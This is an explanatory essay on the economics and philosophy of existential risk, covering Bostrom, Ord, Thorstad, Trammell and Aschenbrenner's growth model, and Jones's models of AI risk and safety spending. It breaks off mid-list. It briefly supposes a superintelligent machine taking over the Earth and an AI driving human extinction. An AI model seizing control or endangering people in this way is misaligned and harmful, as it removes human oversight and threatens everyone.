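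The hypothesis also doesn't specify when a black ball would arrive. An arrival in either 2035 or 5000 would make it true, so a person can believe it without thinking the hazard rate is high today. Bostrom offers it as a way of thinking about what could go wrong, which seems the right use for it.

Some critics accept that black balls exist but object to Bostrom's remedy, which would be far stronger policing and global governance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, assumes that the urn contains some black balls but disputes the case for building mass surveillance before one appears. Bostrom himself does not say whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh its dangers.

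He rejects stopping all technological development. That would require an end to inventive activity almost everywhere, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He instead recommends avoiding particular dangers, such as research on separating uranium isotopes by laser, which could make bomb material cheaper to produce and bring the real world a little closer to "easy nukes".

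### Why longtermists put safety before speed

Marc Andreessen argues that delay kills people who are waiting for new inventions. Sixteen years before the Vulnerable World paper, Bostrom had considered a much larger cost of delay. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the energy that stars are pouring into empty space and estimates how many lives it could support:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars.
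2. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once.
3. At one lifetime per century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster costs more than 10^13 possible lives, or over ten trillion.

If computers could run human minds, each second of delay would lose about 10^29 lives. For a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

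Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a civilisation that destroys itself loses everything. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now would delay space settlement by years or decades. Suppose the future would last a billion years, each equally valuable. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total value. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point saves an expected 1% of that value, or ten million years' worth, and Bostrom says such a reduction is worth a delay of over ten million years. On the same assumptions, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

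This exchange rate is the main reason longtermists rank safety above speed. But if a delay raised total risk even slightly, the same calculation would favour going faster.

The exchange rate also depends on caring about people who don't yet exist. Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who are alive now or who will exist anyway. For this person, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living, which is terrible but comparable with the harm from poverty and disease. Speed also matters more, because people who die of old age this century will miss whatever advanced technology could have given them. Bostrom took up this point of view in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

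### Bringing the end forward

Even without Bostrom's point about galaxies, a person might favour faster progress because life has been getting better and it would be good to reach the better years sooner. Ord found a gap in this argument. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he represents the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve showing how well things are going at each moment. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, he asks what happens to that area if a burst of progress puts everything, from science to moral norms, one year ahead of where it would have been.

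Whether speeding up progress is beneficial depends on what ends the civilisation. Imagine a civilisation that lasts five years, with a quality of life of 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose all progress moves forward by a year, so that the civilisation starts at 2. If an asteroid destroys it on a fixed date, it still gets five years, at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the total rises to 20. But if it destroys itself soon after inventing some weapon, the weapon also arrives a year early. The civilisation then gets only four years, at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total falls to 14 because it loses its first year without gaining a better one at the end.

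We can't tell these cases apart from a long record of improvement, because lives in both civilisations would improve every year until the end. Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because progress often continues forever in their models. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each generation receives benefits early at the expense of the next and the debt never comes due.

Ord does not claim that advancing progress is bad, and he leaves open which kind of ending is more likely. He considers the reply that faster progress would protect people from natural disasters sooner, but natural risk is so low that there is little to remove. He also says his argument does not affect the claim that progress is better than stagnation. Jason Crawford could therefore accept Ord's whole argument and still want to prevent a slowdown that might become permanent.

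As Ord acknowledges, the two endings are extremes, and nuclear war fits neither exactly. He lists it among the disasters that progress brings forward, and faster progress in physics would have brought the bomb sooner. But the arsenals are also a state risk, so progress that removed the danger a year sooner would make humanity safer. The Progress Forum question *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* received only one answer, which cites an economic argument of this kind by Leopold Aschenbrenner.

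Speeding up only some kinds of progress would avoid the problem. But Ord reasons that if advancing everything is harmful on balance and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even more harmful than advancing everything. That could mean putting more effort into morals and institutions and deliberately delaying parts of science and technology. Progress writers may not like this conclusion.

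These authors want most technology to continue, but they think its dangers are serious enough to deserve more attention than the speed of its development. Bostrom calls the effect of past inventions on humanity "overwhelmingly positive", and Ord describes himself as "an advocate for progress". Sagan thought every civilisation would have to travel in space to survive.

### Thorstad: if risk stays high, the future is short

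Longtermists often argue that existential risk is high and that reducing it is therefore enormously important. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) presents Thorstad's paper as a challenge to the intuitive assumption that the higher the risk, the more important it is to reduce it. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that risk is high and that future people matter as much as present ones, but shows that high risk can make reducing it less valuable.

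His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives each century the same value *v* and the same risk *r*. The expected value of the future, counting this century, is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries' worth of value. If people removed this century's risk entirely but left every later century as dangerous as before, the sum would become 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5. Removing the risk would thus add one century's worth of value, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

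At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries, and removing this century's risk again adds one century. That gain takes a reduction of only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 20 points when the risk is 20% per century, so each point removed is worth more where risk is low. At a constant 20% per century, one point is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years of civilisation at its present value, whereas Bostrom's figure for one point was over ten million years.

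Thorstad considers several assumptions that could support the longtermist conclusion. If each century is more valuable than the last by a constant amount, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth would be worth only half as much as the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once would be worth five-ninths of a century. The most helpful assumption is a "time of perils", in which risk falls steeply after a short dangerous period, so that surviving this century gives humanity a good chance of a very long future.

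Thorstad's figures below show the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the value of the present century. They apply when the risk is 20% per century for as long as the dangerous period lasts.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
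| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad illustrates the pattern with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving, and it makes sense to spend almost anything to improve those odds. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and would do better to enjoy the time left. A civilisation facing such lasting danger would have more reason to pursue benefits for people alive today. Many accelerationists want something close to this, though they expect a much better future.

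So longtermists need a reason to expect the risk to fall, and Thorstad finds the usual ones weak. He thinks the appeal to growing wisdom is too vague, as described above. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but an engineered pathogen could travel on a spacecraft, and a colony on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. He also doubts the economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety.

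The assumption that risk stays constant needs a defence too. In the discussion under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the EA Forum version of Thorstad's argument, one reader pointed out that humanity could not have survived this long if risk had always been high, so it must have risen recently. The reader saw no reason to think that "low, then high forever" was more likely than "low, then high, then low again", and doubted that a person who woke from a 2,000-year sleep would expect the new world to be as dangerous as ours. Another reader replied that anyone who wakes up must be in a world that survived, and that such worlds are more likely to be safe. That reader also thought a passing illness was a poor analogy for technology. The first reader conceded some of this but still thought that such general grounds could not rule out a short time of perils.

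*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a longer reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. It adds that even a constant risk might be far lower than people assume. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Nicholas Stern's estimate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Someone who found 0.1% and 0.01% equally believable would expect a future of about (1,000 + 10,000)/2 = 5,500 years, much nearer to Ng's 10,000 years than the roughly 1,800 years implied by averaging the two risks.

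The same kind of averaging weakens Thorstad's objection. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century. By his formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16,000 centuries. Someone who gives this scenario only a 1% chance would still value the cut at about 160 centuries. They would have to put the chance below about one in 160,000 for the scenario to contribute less than the tenth of a century that the constant-risk model gives. Some philosophers distrust any argument that multiplies small probabilities by enormous values, and may reject this one. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that other common errors also inflate the value of reducing risk.

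He has shown that a high risk today does not by itself make reducing that risk overwhelmingly important, and that longtermists need to explain how the danger will end, but he has not shown that it won't end. He sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, because he thought it raised too many questions for one paper. Many longtermists regard AI as the greatest danger of this century, but it may also be the most likely way for the time of perils to end.

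## Growth models: does faster progress lower total risk?

Thorstad asked longtermists to explain why the time of perils should end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer in "Existential Risk and Growth" that people may become rich enough to want safety more than further consumption. If so, they argue, faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even when it raises risk in the near term.

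### Less time at each dangerous level

In their simplest case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate δ depend only on the overall level of technology, A. Nobody can do anything to make a given level safer. Some levels may be more dangerous than the ones before them and others less so, but technology keeps rising and passes through each level once. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is cumulative risk:

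X = ∫ δ(A) dt

Since technology passes each level only once, adding up the risk level by level gives the same total:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology rises, so 1/Ȧ is the time people spend at each level. Faster progress shortens that time without changing δ(A), so cumulative risk falls. Suppose the hazard stays at 0.2% a year while technology doubles. At 2% growth, the doubling takes about 35 years and adds 0.07 to cumulative risk. At 4% growth, it takes about 17 years and adds half as much.

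The result holds even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one. Faster progress then makes the yearly risk climb more quickly, but people also leave the dangerous levels sooner.

Even in this simple setting, the argument holds only if the acceleration is lasting and cumulative risk is finite. If a burst of progress raises technology for a while before it returns to its old path, people only spend some time in a different state, which may be riskier. Cumulative risk is finite only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration can't prevent it but can bring it forward.

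A permanent acceleration can do more, because it can make an infinite total hazard finite. For example, suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology rises by the same amount every year, the hazard falls so slowly that the total grows without limit. Speeding this up to a constant percentage every year makes the total finite, so survival becomes possible.

Permanent stagnation has the opposite effect. A society that stops at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year has only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. If such shocks kept recurring, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

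A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought this reasoning might fail if present risk is low and the coming peak in risk is high enough. Suppose a society could stop advancing at a hazard of 0.01% a year, which would give it an expected 10,000 years. If it continued, it would face a cumulative hazard of 5 before reaching safety, which leaves a 0.7% chance of an indefinite future. Continuing is better by the paper's measure, the chance of surviving forever, because that chance is zero for the stagnant society. But continuing gives a longer expected survival only if the safe future would last more than about 1.5 million years. The case against stagnation therefore depends partly on how much people care about the very distant future.

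### A society that can buy safety

The model so far gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. The authors admit that if technology has raised the hazard up to now, accelerating progress to reverse the trend would rely on "blind hope". They therefore let society in the model choose how much to spend on safety.

Technology sets the most that people could consume, A. They actually consume C = A·x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and they give up the rest to reduce risk. They might do this by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a profitable but dangerous method of production. The hazard rate is then

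δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous the world becomes as technology advances, and β measures how strongly sacrifice reduces the danger. In the paper's example, α = 1 and β = 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the whole gain on safety would consume as much as before and face half the hazard.

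That option exists only if β is greater than α. If β were smaller, people could keep the hazard from rising only by steadily cutting their consumption to almost nothing, which the paper regards as another way of destroying civilisation.

A hypothetical planner chooses x at each moment to maximise expected wellbeing, discounting the future at 2% a year in the paper's example. The planner is not a longtermist, since at that rate wellbeing a century from now counts for about 14% as much as wellbeing today. While society is poor, extra consumption adds a lot to wellbeing and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner accepts each risky technology as it arrives and the hazard rises. As society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and everyone has more to lose. Eventually the planner starts giving up some consumption for safety, and the hazard begins to fall.

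Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop. Later economists looked for a similar pattern in pollution, and the hazard formula closely resembles one that Nancy Stokey used for environmental damage in 1998.

The planner's choices strengthen the case for speed. Faster growth means society is sooner rich enough to be willing to make large sacrifices to reduce risk. It can also make the planner stricter today, because a better future is worth more effort to protect. A permanent rise in the level of technology changes her policy in much the same way as a proportional cut in her discount rate. Philosophers such as Parfit and Ord have argued that people should care more about future generations, and in this model growth leads an impatient society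 to act as if it cared more about them.

Growth makes people safer in the model largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, so the result is not an argument against regulation. With the paper's numbers, once the planner starts to make sacrifices, x falls by at least 1.2% a year. A century later, people would consume less than a third of what they could. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that Marc Andreessen's reaction to proposals for heavy AI regulation might be read as the view that x should never fall far below one, and that nothing in their paper supports this view.

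### Why survival depends on γ

Whether safety spending is ever enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing whether they are rich or poor. If γ is above 1, a doubling adds less for the rich, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. For example, if γ is 1.5, doubling a poor person's consumption adds ten times as much wellbeing as doubling the consumption of someone who starts with 100 times as much.

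The planner weighs what people would lose by consuming 1% less against what they would gain in safety. That gain is larger when the hazard is higher and when civilisation has a more valuable future, V. Once she is making sacrifices, her best policy satisfies

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β·V)

The numerator is the value of a proportional increase in consumption. If γ is above 1, this value shrinks as people get richer, while V levels off because wellbeing has an upper limit. The hazard therefore keeps falling exponentially and cumulative risk is finite, so civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

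If γ is below 1, richer people have more to lose, but each additional percentage point of consumption is also worth more to them. The top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, and the hazard settles at a constant positive level, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, but the cumulative hazard still grows without limit.

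Faster progress can do harm when γ is below 1. With γ at 0.5 and the paper's other numbers, the hazard would settle at 0.5% a year, which gives civilisation a life expectancy of about 200 years. A society that stopped growing when its hazard was 0.1% a year could expect to last 1,000 years. Neither would survive forever, but the growing one would probably end much sooner.

A value of γ slightly above 1 makes survival possible but doesn't make it likely. At 1.5 the hazard eventually halves about every 170 years, while at 1.1 each halving takes more than 700 years. Macroeconomic estimates of γ are commonly between 1 and 2, which lends some support to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. But economists infer these values from ordinary decisions, such as how much people work when their wages change, and nobody has observed a society deciding how much to spend to avoid its own extinction.

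Growth can also be too slow even if it never stops. If technology rises only as a power of time, t^k, survival requires

k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

With the paper's numbers, the threshold is 5. A society whose technology improved by the same amount every year (k = 1) would certainly suffer a catastrophe. The December 2024 text mistakenly prints α − β instead of β − α, which would make the threshold negative.

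### The worked example

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats the present as its 75th year. It uses a γ of 1.5, technological growth of 2% a year, and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard keeps rising for about 25 years, peaks at just under 0.2%, and then declines. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

That figure is only an illustration. The authors chose α, β and δ̄ partly to give a clear picture, with the peak at about the hundredth year. The simulated society also sacrifices nothing for safety until the peak, which the authors call potentially unappealing. Real societies already spend something on safety. Ord put direct spending on existential risk at about $100 million in 2020, and the authors think this is probably a great underestimate of the relevant total, because regulation also makes people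 forgo consumption.

Only about a twelfth of the remaining cumulative risk comes before the peak, because the hazard falls so slowly afterwards. People would therefore still not be safe after the peak, and would have to keep making large and growing sacrifices for centuries.

To measure the effect of speed, the authors suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead today and then grows at 2% as before:

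1. The jump multiplies technology by e^0.2, or about 1.22.
2. Civilisation skips ten years in which the hazard would have risen from 0.1% to 0.12%.
3. Cumulative risk falls by 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.011.
4. The chance of survival is multiplied by e^0.011, or about 1.011. It rises from 65% by about 0.7 percentage points.

A gain of 0.7 points is enormous if one accepts Bostrom's arithmetic about the value of the future, but it is less impressive next to what direct safety measures might achieve. In the same simulation, doubling the growth rate for ten years would raise the chance of survival by about 0.8 points. Halving the hazard for the next twenty years while growth stayed at 2% would do as much, because either policy halves the risk people face during the same amount of technological progress. It is unclear which would be easier, but governments have never found a reliable way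 to double world growth.

### When safety keeps its own timetable

All of this assumes that an acceleration moves everything forward together, or that a planner adjusts safety to the new pace. The paper also gives a simple example in which neither happens. The hazard is A·x, where x now stands for the danger that remains after people apply all their safety tools and policies. Those tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule, so x = 1/(1 + t)² however fast other technology advances.

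If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard falls quickly enough to limit cumulative risk to 2, which gives about a 14% chance of survival. If A instead grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite. In this case, faster growth reduces the chance of survival to zero.

Much of what keeps people safe takes calendar time. Diplomats need years to negotiate a treaty, and inspectors need years to learn what to look for. Faster technology can help them somewhat, but it can't give them twenty years of experience in five. The case for general acceleration is therefore stronger where protection comes from technology and wealth, as with vaccines, than where it comes from institutions that mature slowly.

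### Risk from the speed itself

The models described so far include only state risk. To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also let the hazard depend on Ȧ, the speed of technological development, raised to a power ζ. Without a safety policy, the effect of acceleration depends on whether ζ is above or below 1.

Suppose a society has 100 dangerous experiments to carry out. If each carries the same risk whenever it happens, ζ is 1, and running them over ten years is as dangerous as running them over fifty. The Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes this in his "Russian roulette" model of technology. If laboratories make more mistakes when they run many experiments at once, ζ is above 1 and hurrying raises the total risk. If running them together makes each one safer, ζ is below 1 and hurrying lowers the total risk.

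Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk, and then there can be a best speed. An invented hazard rate, which does not come from the paper, shows how. Let g be the yearly growth of technology, and let the hazard be

0.001 + 2.5g²

The first term is a state risk of 0.1% a year, and the second is a transition risk that quadruples when growth doubles. The table shows the cumulative risk while technology grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), which takes 1/g years.

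| Growth per year | Years needed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4% | 25 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.505 |

The safest speed here is 2% a year. Going somewhat faster or slower makes little difference, but at 20% a year, a pace some people expect from advanced AI, the transition risk alone is five times the total risk at the safest speed. The safest speed would rise to 4% if the state risk were four times as high, and fall to zero if present technology carried no risk.

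A planner who responds well to risk can tolerate much faster development. In the paper's model, once she has begun to make sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative transition risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the numbers used above. Faster development makes her cut x further, and in the model one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. Testing wastewater for new pathogens works like this because the same testing can cover one laboratory or a hundred, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. The paper says that its formula overstates this effect and offers it as an illustration rather than a thorough study of transition risk.

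The limit on ζ is still 1 before the planner begins to make sacrifices, and in the paper's simulation the present falls in that early period. So the more reassuring result applies to a future society that already takes existential risk seriously, and may not apply to ours.

### How the claim changed

Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of the paper alone in 2020. In its model, researchers can work on either consumption or safety, and the outcome depends on a "scale effect", which is how much more dangerous the world becomes when the whole economy grows and safety keeps the same share of it. If the effect is moderate, growth raises risk at first but improves the chance of long-run survival. If it is very large, catastrophe may be unavoidable. Aschenbrenner's *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* argues for a popular audience that stagnation is the risk and that growth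 leads to safety.

According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad objected that the early model tied existential risk to consumption, although new technology plausibly causes the worst of that risk. The 2024 model avoids this problem by making the hazard depend directly on technology, and its results still favour faster progress.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote in the abstract of their 2024 working paper that acceleration "typically decreases the risk" that a catastrophe ever occurs. In the December 2024 text, they added that acceleration typically raises that risk only if policy fails very badly or if speed itself causes much of the danger.

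In their December 2025 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner shifted the emphasis to the growth rate that minimises risk, which they call typically positive and possibly high. Below that rate, faster progress both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, while above it people must choose between more consumption and less risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, cites a further version dated 5 January 2026.

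The newer claim is easier to defend than the older one, but it gives less support to people who want technology to advance as fast as possible. Readers can easily miss this. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an enthusiastic commentary in a business newsletter, quotes the paper's explanation that the safest growth rate stays above zero as long as any state risk exists, but can be finite if faster experimentation raises the hazard more than proportionally. The newsletter nevertheless advises executives that risk can only be "outrun". In a May 2026 lecture, Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh more accurately took the paper to show that faster growth can raise or reduce existential risk depending on how it affects protection.

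The safest speed may be above zero but still very low, depending on how dangerous existing technology is. The paper's figure of 0.1% a year may be much too high for this purpose. Ord's *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from nuclear war and from climate change at about one in a thousand each over the next century, and attributes most of the century's risk to AI and engineered pandemics. If nuclear war and climate change made up all the state risk, it would be about 0.002% a year, and the safest speed in the invented example above would drop from 2% to about 0.3%.

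### Governments that compete

No planner governs the world, and countries spend money on weapons and dangerous technology because they fear that a rival will conquer them. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argued that the level of consumption is not the main problem, since countries may keep spending this way however rich they become. He thought that if they could resolve this rivalry and understood the risks well, they could have both very low risk and high consumption.

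Companies may behave in a similar way. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on balance. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI's expected arrival earlier. A larger prize therefore doesn't make these firms more careful, whereas greater wealth does make the planner more careful.

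Trammell and Aschenbrenner can reply that policy need not be perfect. Their planner already discounts the future heavily, and governments that care too little about survival may still come to care enough as they grow richer. But suppose governments act as if survival were worth a twentieth of its true value, as a country with 5% of the world's people might if it considered only its own citizens. By a rough calculation with the paper's numbers, they would start making sacrifices for survival about a century later than the planner, when the hazard had reached roughly 1.5% a year. The chance of surviving from today onward would be less than 5%, instead of 65%.

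Faster growth would probably still help in that calculation, because it would bring the late turn sooner. Shulman's objection is more serious if competition also gets worse as technology advances and governments therefore never make the turn. The authors accept that bad policy could weaken or overturn their result, and they cite work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley arguing that governments spend far too little on reducing existential risk, even by conventional economic standards.

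### Centuries and years

In the discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, another reader of the early paper asked why many of its graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually talk about the next 20 to 100. The question applies to the 2024 simulation too. At 2% growth, people will be only about 22% richer in ten years. If superintelligence arrives by then, they will have had little time to become richer and therefore more careful.

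The model can accommodate faster growth because the hazard depends on the level of technology rather than the date. If AI raised growth from 2% to 20% a year, the change that now takes a century would take a decade, and the wealth that makes people want safety would also arrive sooner. This would help only if people turned their new wealth into working safety measures at the same pace.

Trammell has given a reason to doubt that every kind of work can speed up so much. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, he pointed out that however many engineers a company sends to improve an assembly line, there is a limit to the progress they can make in five minutes. Some work has to happen in sequence. If safety research needs a long series of experiments, each depending on the last, it may fall behind even with unlimited AI researchers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab,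 Trammell is now studying how much the need for such experiments slows research, and how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect the risk of catastrophe.

### Speeding up AI alone

In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, James Pethokoukis, who favours faster growth, used the December 2024 paper to argue for speeding up AI. He reasoned that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty would expose people to its risks for less time. He concluded that slowing AI may be the biggest risk.

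The paper doesn't support that conclusion, because its main results concern a balanced acceleration of all technology. Also, taking the ten steps faster lowers total risk only if the danger comes from the time spent between them. If the danger comes from taking each step, going faster may leave total risk unchanged or increase it.

Trammell has since become more doubtful about the model. He told Epoch AI that he had been "led astray" by relying too heavily on a picture in which AI can only move people faster or slower along a fixed path. But technology can develop in many directions, and speeding up one part more than the rest could undermine conclusions drawn from past growth.

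He is also less sure that richer people will always want more safety. That assumption works best when growth brings more of the same goods. In his example, a subject of the Golden Horde, a Mongol state, would value a second horse highly and a thousandth hardly at all. But no number of horses would give him what a middle-class American enjoys today. New kinds of goods can make extra consumption valuable again as people lose interest in the old ones. If AI led to pills that prevented ageing, or devices that produced intense pleasure directly, people might accept a higher chance of disaster to get them sooner.

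Trammell doesn't think this has been the usual pattern. Richer societies have generally spent a larger share of their income on medicine, although he notes that the share has fallen slightly in the United States and other advanced countries in recent years. The effect of accelerating AI would depend on which technologies it improved first. An AI that improved vaccines, monitoring and AI control methods as quickly as weapons would resemble the paper's balanced acceleration. If it improved weapons years before the defences, the result would be closer to the counterexample, in which going faster removes any chance of survival.

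## Models of how much risk to accept and how fast to go

Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the pace of progress that makes survival most likely. Other researchers take the danger as given and ask how much of it people should accept in exchange for a new technology's benefits, and how quickly they should then proceed. They count wealth, health and lost time as well as survival, so some recommend accepting risks that look shocking at first. Most of their models are about AI.

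### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by about 10% for each year people run it, whereas growth in the United States has averaged 2% a year. Each year of use also carries some chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run the AI, and if they survive, they keep the higher consumption forever.

The choice depends on what a year of life is worth. With a 1% chance of extinction per year of use, the reasoning goes like this:

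1. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.
2. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%.
3. It also brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6%.
4. The gain is larger, so people should continue. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when it is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

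How soon they reach that point again depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (γ).

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With a γ of 1, people should use the AI for forty years if the yearly chance of extinction is 1%. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss in step 3 is 12% and people should never switch the AI on, whatever their γ. The advice therefore depends heavily on the risk figures, both of which Jones calls "completely made up".

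Even unlimited wealth would not justify a large risk of extinction if γ is 2 or more, because wellbeing then has an upper limit. With Jones's numbers and a γ of 2, an average American's life today has a value of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. A gamble for that gain is not worth taking if the chance of extinction is more than one in seven. If γ is 3, the limit is about one in thirteen.

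People with different incomes would also disagree. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept up to a 4% chance of extinction for the first year of AI, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%.

The answer changes if AI also lowers the death rate. A rich person gains little from more consumption, but an extra year of life stays valuable however rich people become. Suppose people care only about their own survival, so that dying because of AI is about as bad as dying of cancer. If 1% of people die each year and everyone discounts the future by another 1% a year, a person's remaining life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years. Halving the death rate would raise that to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years, and a 25% risk of extinction would cancel the gain. In Jones's fuller model, even people with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of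 about 25% to halve mortality.

Jones gives the people in his simple model only two options, to gamble on AI or to live as they do now forever. With only these options, the number of future people has no effect on his result, because everyone who would lose a life if the gamble failed would be richer if it succeeded. If people could instead wait for safer AI, future generations would lose little from the delay and gain a better chance of existing. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option to pause while safety improves. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases where the original had shown none.

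### Paying for better odds

People can also spend money to reduce the risk before taking it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the covid pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones calculates that if the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, provided the spending reduces the risk. In most of his simulations, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to his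 business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). The average across his simulations is 8%, which he called "stunning", according to DT Next.

Klement, in *preventing the terminator scenario*, a newsletter for investors, shows how the best amount of safety spending changes with the assumptions. Halving the assumed risk brings it to 8.3% of GDP. If safety spending can remove only 20% of the risk instead of half, it is 5.9%. If people also value the lives of future generations, it rises to 29.5%.

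Accepting a 25% risk in one paper is consistent with spending heavily to reduce it in the other. A patient may agree to a dangerous operation and still pay a great deal for a better surgeon. The weaker part of the 2025 argument is its assumption about how much risk the spending would remove. Nobody knows whether an extra $300 billion a year would halve the risk from AI or barely reduce it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similar conclusion about spending. It compares scenarios ranging from extinction to extreme abundance and finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety. In some cases, a rational person would prefer that nobody build the technology.

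### Bostrom's patient

In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", Bostrom takes the point about mortality much further. He counts only the interests of people alive now and stresses that all of them will die without a radical advance in medicine. He therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation.

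His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it:

1. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. (Life expectancy is about 73 and half of the world's people are younger than their early thirties.)
2. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. At that rate a person would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years on average.
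3. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after the decision to launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
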